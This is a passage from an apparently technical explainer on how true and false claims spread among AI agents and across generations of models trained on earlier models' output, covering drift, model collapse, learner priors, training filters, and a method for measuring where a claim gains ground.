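Small differences in infectiousness can have large effects on cascade size. If each post leads to 0.8 further posts on average, the average cascade has 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 posts. If each leads to 0.9, the average is 10. A claim that agents copy only an eighth more often can therefore reach twice as many of them, and its chains will also be longer. Size and chain length both increase because of the same advantage, so an analyst who reports them as separate signs of appeal is counting it twice.

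With AI agents, a difference between true and false claims that remains after matching cascades on size would help show how the claims spread. Suppose true and false claims each produce cascades of fifty posts, but most copies of the false claims come directly from a single account, while the true claims pass from agent to agent. The false claims may then have spread because of that account's visibility. However, matching on size removes differences in how far claims spread, so it cannot show whether truth helps a claim spread. To test that, the analyst needs adoption rates at equal exposure, as in the crossed design.

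## Testing for selection across generations of models

A claim can also spread when developers train a new generation of models on text that an earlier generation wrote. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, notes that such text makes up over 98 percent of the data in some documented cases of alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves. If a claim becomes more common from one generation to the next, the cause may be chance, a filter that kept it, or the new model's own bias towards it.

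### Retraining as random copying

Suppose a model names version 4 in 10 percent of its answers about the removed function and version 3 in the rest. A developer collects 1,000 answers and trains a new model on them. In the simplest case, the new model gives each answer exactly as often as it appears in the training sample. If 104 of the 1,000 answers name version 4, the new model names it 10.4 percent of the time, and the developer draws the next sample from that model.

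This process is exactly the Wright-Fisher model, with the 1,000 training answers as the population. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) drew the same comparison for language models, with words in place of genetic variants.

Diversity, *H*, is the chance that two random answers differ. Two answers from the new model trace back to the same training answer with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the sample, and in that case they must agree. Average diversity after *t* generations is therefore

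*H*ₜ = *H*₀(1 − 1/*n*)^*t*.

With 1,000 samples, diversity takes about 693 generations to halve. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* for a simple language model in which *n* counts only the training samples for one context. For a claim about the removed function, the relevant *n* is therefore the number of training passages that address that question, which may be only forty in a corpus of a billion words.

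Rare claims can disappear much sooner. A claim with frequency *p* is missing from *M* independent samples with probability

(1 − *p*)^*M*.

If *M* is 1,000, a claim at 0.1 percent is missing 37 percent of the time, and a claim at 1 percent only 0.004 percent of the time. In this simple model, a missing claim never returns. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its original count. By the paper's formula, a claim that starts with 100 of 1,000 answers has at least a 63 percent chance of surviving 100 generations.

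The same model shows how much a claim's share can change by chance. For a claim that starts at 10 percent, the typical change is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or about one percentage point, in one generation and about 1.6 points over three. If version 4 rises from 10 to 60 percent in three generations, that is thirty times the typical change, so sampling drift is not the cause.

### When 1,000 samples count as ten

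That conclusion depends on the 1,000 answers being independent. Suppose they come from ten long documents, each repeating a single answer a hundred times. The effective *n* is then 10, and the typical change in one generation is 9.5 points. Random copying would now take a claim from 10 percent to 60 percent or more in three generations about 2 percent of the time. An analyst who follows fifty such claims should expect one to rise that much by chance.

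If answers within a document agree only partly, the formula for correlated forecasts applies to each document. With a correlation of 0.5, a document of 100 answers counts as about two independent ones, and the ten documents together count as about 20. A single answer that appears many times can similarly reduce the effective *n*, which is the square of the total number of answers divided by the sum of the squared copy counts. For 900 unique answers and one answer that appears 100 times, it is 1,000²/(900 + 100²), or about 92.

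Keeping old text, by contrast, slows drift. Søren Riis's *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* models a corpus in which each generation replaces a random fraction α of the text. For large samples, a population of *n* then drifts as slowly as a fully replaced population of *n*/(α(2 − α)). If each generation replaces a quarter of 1,000 answers, they drift like a population of about 2,300. This delays the outcome but does not change any claim's chance of taking over.

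### Model collapse and the drift baseline

Researchers first studied repeated retraining mainly as a cause of worse models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained on their predecessors' output lose the rare parts of the original data, a problem called model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) summarises a simple example from that work. A program fits a bell curve to some data, draws a new sample of the same size from the curve, and repeats the process with each new sample. The mean can move arbitrarily far from the true value, while the spread shrinks towards zero.

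Xu and colleagues describe retraining as a random walk in which the sample size determines the length of the steps and any bias in the fitting determines their direction. They also show that if each sample is twice the size of the one before, the variance of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its value after the first step.

Riis measured the loss in n-gram models, which choose each word by how often it followed the previous few words in the training text. After 12 generations of full replacement, 47 percent of Arthur Conan Doyle's vocabulary remained, along with 45 percent of Jane Austen's and 41 percent of Charles Darwin's. Only 17 to 21 percent of their three-word sequences survived. Riis also added unusual spellings to Austen's text. Retraining removed many of them, but it also removed rare words that Austen had used, because drift removes rare items whether or not they are correct.

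*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) used drift as a baseline for testing real models. Le trained trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, on books by Darwin and Herman Melville. Each of 12 generations learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks. Le simulated drift by drawing words at random in proportion to their counts in the previous text, which required no tuning. With no fresh text, the models' training text kept 20 percent of the rare words from Darwin and 18 percent of those from Melville, exactly as the simulation predicted. Across all generations and mixtures of fresh and generated text, the simulation's largest error was under three percentage points.

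The drift baseline did not fit the results for OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model. It predicted that 33 percent of rare words would remain after ten generations, but 59 percent did. Le had restarted every generation from the same pretrained model, which probably kept reintroducing rare words. This departure from drift is a sign of prior pull, and it occurred without a filter.

### Smoothing and sharpening

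Gilestro measured such departures in small networks by comparing them with a simulation of exact copying. Two sequence-generating networks, one recurrent and one feedforward, smoothed the distribution, giving some probability to items missing from their training data. They lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts, but also produced false variants. An image network sharpened the distribution, making items that were already common more so. It began with thirty kinds of handwritten digit and produced only one kind after fifteen generations.

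Gilestro reproduced both effects by adding one adjustable number to the drift model. This number was a mutation rate towards a prior for smoothing and a temperature for sharpening. An analyst can therefore estimate a model's usual bias first, then test whether a claim's rise exceeds what that bias would produce.

The settings used to generate training text can also sharpen the distribution. For one-word answers, a temperature of 0.5 acts like conformity with a *D* of 2 and would cut a claim from 10 percent to 1.2 percent in one generation. Nucleus sampling discards the least likely words, so it can eliminate a claim in one generation. With a cut-off of 95 percent, version 4 disappears if version 3 already has a probability of 96 percent. An analyst who overlooks these settings may wrongly attribute the change to the filter or the new model.

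### How much real data is enough?

Fresh human text can stop the loss of diversity. Gilestro calculated the long-run result when each training set contains *n* samples from the parent model and *m* new samples of real data. If *m* is much smaller than *n*, the share of the original diversity that remains is about

2*m*/(2*m* + 1).

The diversity kept depends on the number of real samples in each generation, not their share of the training set. One real sample per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95 percent, whether the parent supplies 200 samples or two million. Conservation biologists have a similar rule that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population diverse.

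The rule applies to average diversity, which depends mostly on common claims. A claim that appears in one of every 10,000 real samples needs about 10,000 real samples per generation, and even then it is missing from 37 percent of batches. In Le's trigram models with 10 percent fresh text, each generation received about 3,000 real words and punctuation marks. By Gilestro's formula, that is enough to keep over 99.9 percent of diversity, but only about half of the rare words remained.

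The trained networks also needed more real data than the formula suggests. In Gilestro's simulation, real data had to make up about 5 percent of a small training set to keep 95 percent of diversity, while the image network needed about 10 percent to keep drawing all thirty kinds of digit. The subject of the data also matters. In a simulation with ten topics, devoting all the real data to one topic saved about half of that topic's rare items, compared with 7 percent when the same amount was divided equally among all ten.

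Real data by itself can also change how common a claim is. Suppose a tenth of the training set is fresh text and the parent model generated the rest. If 80 percent of the relevant passages in the fresh text name version 4, and 10 percent of those in the generated text do, the expected share in the training set is 17 percent, even with no filter or learning bias. So an analyst should count the claims in fresh and generated text separately.

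### Why chains converge on the learner's prior

Cognitive scientists study a similar process called iterated learning, in which each person or model learns from the output of the one before. In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that, whatever data the chain starts with, the learners' explanations come over time to follow their shared prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before they see any data. The proof applies to learners that follow Bayes' rule, infer an explanation by sampling from their updated beliefs, and produce new data from it.

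For example, suppose the prior has the same effect as 100 extra training answers, of which 60 name version 4 and 40 name version 3. If 100 of 1,000 real training answers name version 4, its expected share in the new model is (100 + 60)/(1,000 + 100), or 14.5 percent. The expected share rises to 18.7 and then 22.4 percent over the next two generations, and continues towards 60 percent. With 100 training answers instead of 1,000, the same prior would raise the expected share from 10 to 35 percent in one generation. A smaller sample therefore strengthens the effect of the prior as well as drift.

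*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) describes how researchers use such chains to reveal a model's prior, for example about everyday quantities. It also distinguishes models that choose at random from those that choose deterministically. The theorem assumes random choice, and a learner that always gave its most likely answer would exaggerate its bias.

Some priors favour agreement without favouring a particular answer. Florencia Reali and Griffiths extended the theory in 2009 to learners who tend to make inconsistent word use more regular. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, cite a parameter of about 0.03 for such a prior. When two words compete, a learner with this prior expects that in about 87 percent of cases one of them will account for more than 99 percent of uses. Either word can become dominant, so the outcome looks much like drift.

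If the prior favours one claim, a version of Yang's slope test can detect it, because chains that start from different shares will end near the same share. Guo and colleagues did something similar with the language model LLaMA-2-7B. In each of ten generations, they retrained the original model on 50,000 passages, starting from either ordinary text or artificially regular text. Their measure of how systematically sentence form matches meaning began at 0.41 for the ordinary text and 0.52 for the regular text, but ended at 0.31 and 0.33.

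The share of regular verb forms also rose from 62 to 87 percent in English, with similar increases in German and Turkish. For example, "wrung" became "wringed". Drift should lower regularity as often as it raises it, so these increases are good evidence of a bias. However, some of the bias may come from the sampling settings rather than the learner. Guo and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.8 with nucleus sampling, and both settings favour common patterns.

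### Filters as selection

Developers often discard part of a model's output before training on it. If a filter keeps one claim more often than another, it multiplies that claim's odds in every generation. A rise from 10 to 60 percent changes the odds from 1:9 to 3:2, a factor of 13.5. A filter that kept version 4 about 2.4 times as often as version 3 could produce this rise in three generations. The developer can check this by counting how often the filter discards each version.

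*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly retraining a model on outputs people select according to a fixed reward maximises the expected reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where people's preferences also change as they see more of the model's output. Without outside data, whichever variant has an initial advantage eventually dominates, but with enough outside data the system reaches the same outcome from any starting point.

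Riis modeled how filtering affects text more generally. Agents can look several words ahead when they write, and later agents learn from what they publish. If agents publish whatever they generate, the text becomes so predictable from a short context that looking ahead no longer helps. If a filtering rule rewards quality, correctness or novelty, longer patterns can survive.

In a matched experiment with a vocabulary of five symbols, Riis measured how far the text differed from what a short context would predict. The difference fell almost to zero without the rule and levelled off above zero with it. The paper gives the remaining difference as both 2.57 bits and 0.109, so its size is unclear. The proof covers rules that score text gradually, not strict pass-or-fail filters, and it assumes that the rule requires patterns a short-context model cannot produce, so it does not guarantee that a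 quality filter will preserve true claims.

The choice of filter can greatly affect how many rare words remain in a language model's training text. Le trained OPT-125m on the half of its output that the model rated most likely. After ten generations, the training text contained 5 percent of the original rare words, compared with 57 percent for a random half and 59 percent with no filter. Keeping a random half serves as a control because it discards just as much text without regard to content.

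Guo and colleagues used the same kind of control. A larger language model scored passages on how well a reader could answer questions from them and whether they were consistent and could be summarised faithfully. Keeping the best 70 percent held the measure of form and meaning at 0.48 after ten generations, compared with 0.33 for a random 70 percent. The filter also slowed the rise in regular English verb forms, which reached 71 percent instead of 87 percent.

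### Measuring a claim at three points

To find out where a claim gained ground, an analyst can measure its share before filtering, after filtering and after training:

1. Ask the parent model the question many times, using the same prompts and sampling settings as for the training text, and record the share of answers that make the claim.
2. Generate the training text, apply the filter and measure the claim's share in what remains.
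3. Train the child model and ask it the same question in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with at least five random seeds, drawing new text and training a new child each time. Do the same with a random filter that discards as much text.

An analyst with access to a model's probabilities can use them instead of asking questions repeatedly. Le gave OPT-125m phrases such as "X lives in" and compared the probabilities it assigned to 50 city names.

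Suppose a developer draws 4,000 answers from the parent in each of five runs, keeps 1,000 and trains a child on them. These are invented results for version 4:

| | Average share | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's output | 10% | not applicable |
| Filtered training set | 20% | 1.1 points |
| Child's output | 26% | 1.2 points |

The differences between runs reflect sampling. At a share of 20 percent, 1,000 independent answers should give a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, close to the 1.1 observed. If the observed standard deviation were 4 points, the effective *n* would be about 100.

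Sampling cannot explain the average rise from 10 to 20 percent, because chance would typically move an average of five runs by only about half a point. If the share stays near 10 percent with a random filter, the rise comes from the real filter's selection criteria. The odds of version 4 rose from 1:9 to 1:4, so the filter kept version 4 at 2.25 times the rate of version 3. Training then multiplied the odds by another 1.4, raising the share from 20 to 26 percent.

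The second rise could mean that the child leans towards version 4, or that it smooths the distribution, which raises the share of any minority claim. To find out, the analyst can swap the two versions' shares in the training set, so that version 3 has 20 percent. If the child smooths, version 3 should rise to about 26 percent. If it leans towards version 4, version 3 should fall to about 15 percent.

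A child that starts from its parent's weights may also retain claims that are missing from the training set. Le demonstrated this with 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities. In the fastest-changing version, each person had a 40 percent chance of moving between generations. With 30 percent fresh text, models that continued from their parent's weights named a person's former city 21 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for models that restarted from the original pretrained weights. Training one child from each starting point on the same text would show how much of a claim's share comes from memory.

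### Does the filter favour truth or style?

A filter can appear to favour true answers when it responds only to writing style. Suppose it keeps 60 percent of polished answers and 30 percent of plain ones, whether or not they are true. If 80 percent of the true answers are polished but only 40 percent of the false ones are, the filter keeps 54 percent of the true answers and 42 percent of the false ones. If the false answers later become more polished than the true ones, the same filter will keep a larger share of the false answers.

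The analyst can test for this without training a model by running the filter on messages from the design that crosses truth with wording. In this example, true and false messages written in the same style would pass at the same rate.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) similarly separates style from factual correctness in preference data, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. It reports that most of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the chosen ones only in style. Its method uses a language model to identify these pairs, then reverses their effect during training. The pairs are weighted so that the preference for style cancels out. An analyst could sort a filter's decisions in the same way to see how many depend on facts.

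A filter meant to check correctness can still keep wrong claims. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) warns that when models write both programs and the tests for them, only programs that pass those tests are kept. Human reviewers found substantial gaps in such tests. If the model that checks answers about the software library also believes the function was removed in version 4, it will approve that answer even if the library's code shows that the function was removed in version 3. The analyst should therefore check the claims against the code rather than rely on the filter's pass rate.

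A filter that rewards agreement has no outside check. In one of Gilestro's simulations, 60 agents whose scores depended only on agreeing with one another converged on a poor answer. This result follows almost directly from the scoring rule, but it is a useful warning for developers who keep whichever answer most models give.

### Which steps researchers have tried

Most of the exact results come from simple models, but researchers have also tried several steps on pretrained language models:

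| Step | Simple or small models | Pretrained language models |
|---|---|---|
| Compare losses with drift | Trigram models, with a close fit (Le) | OPT-125m, with a poor fit (Le) |
| Look for learning bias | Sequence and image networks (Gilestro) | LLaMA-2-7B from two starting texts (Guo and colleagues) |
| Compare a filter with random removal | Trigram and character models (Le) | OPT-125m (Le); LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B (Guo and colleagues) |
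| Follow factual claims | None | OPT-125m with invented facts and no filter (Le) |

None of these experiments followed the same claim through the parent model's output, a filtered training set and the child model's output. The largest models tested had seven billion parameters, and learning bias may differ in larger ones.

Le's invented people would suit a first full test, because every claim about them has a known answer that the model could not have learned in pretraining. One lineage of ten generations took about three minutes on a consumer graphics card. Twenty lineages would take about an hour, plus the time to generate and filter extra text.
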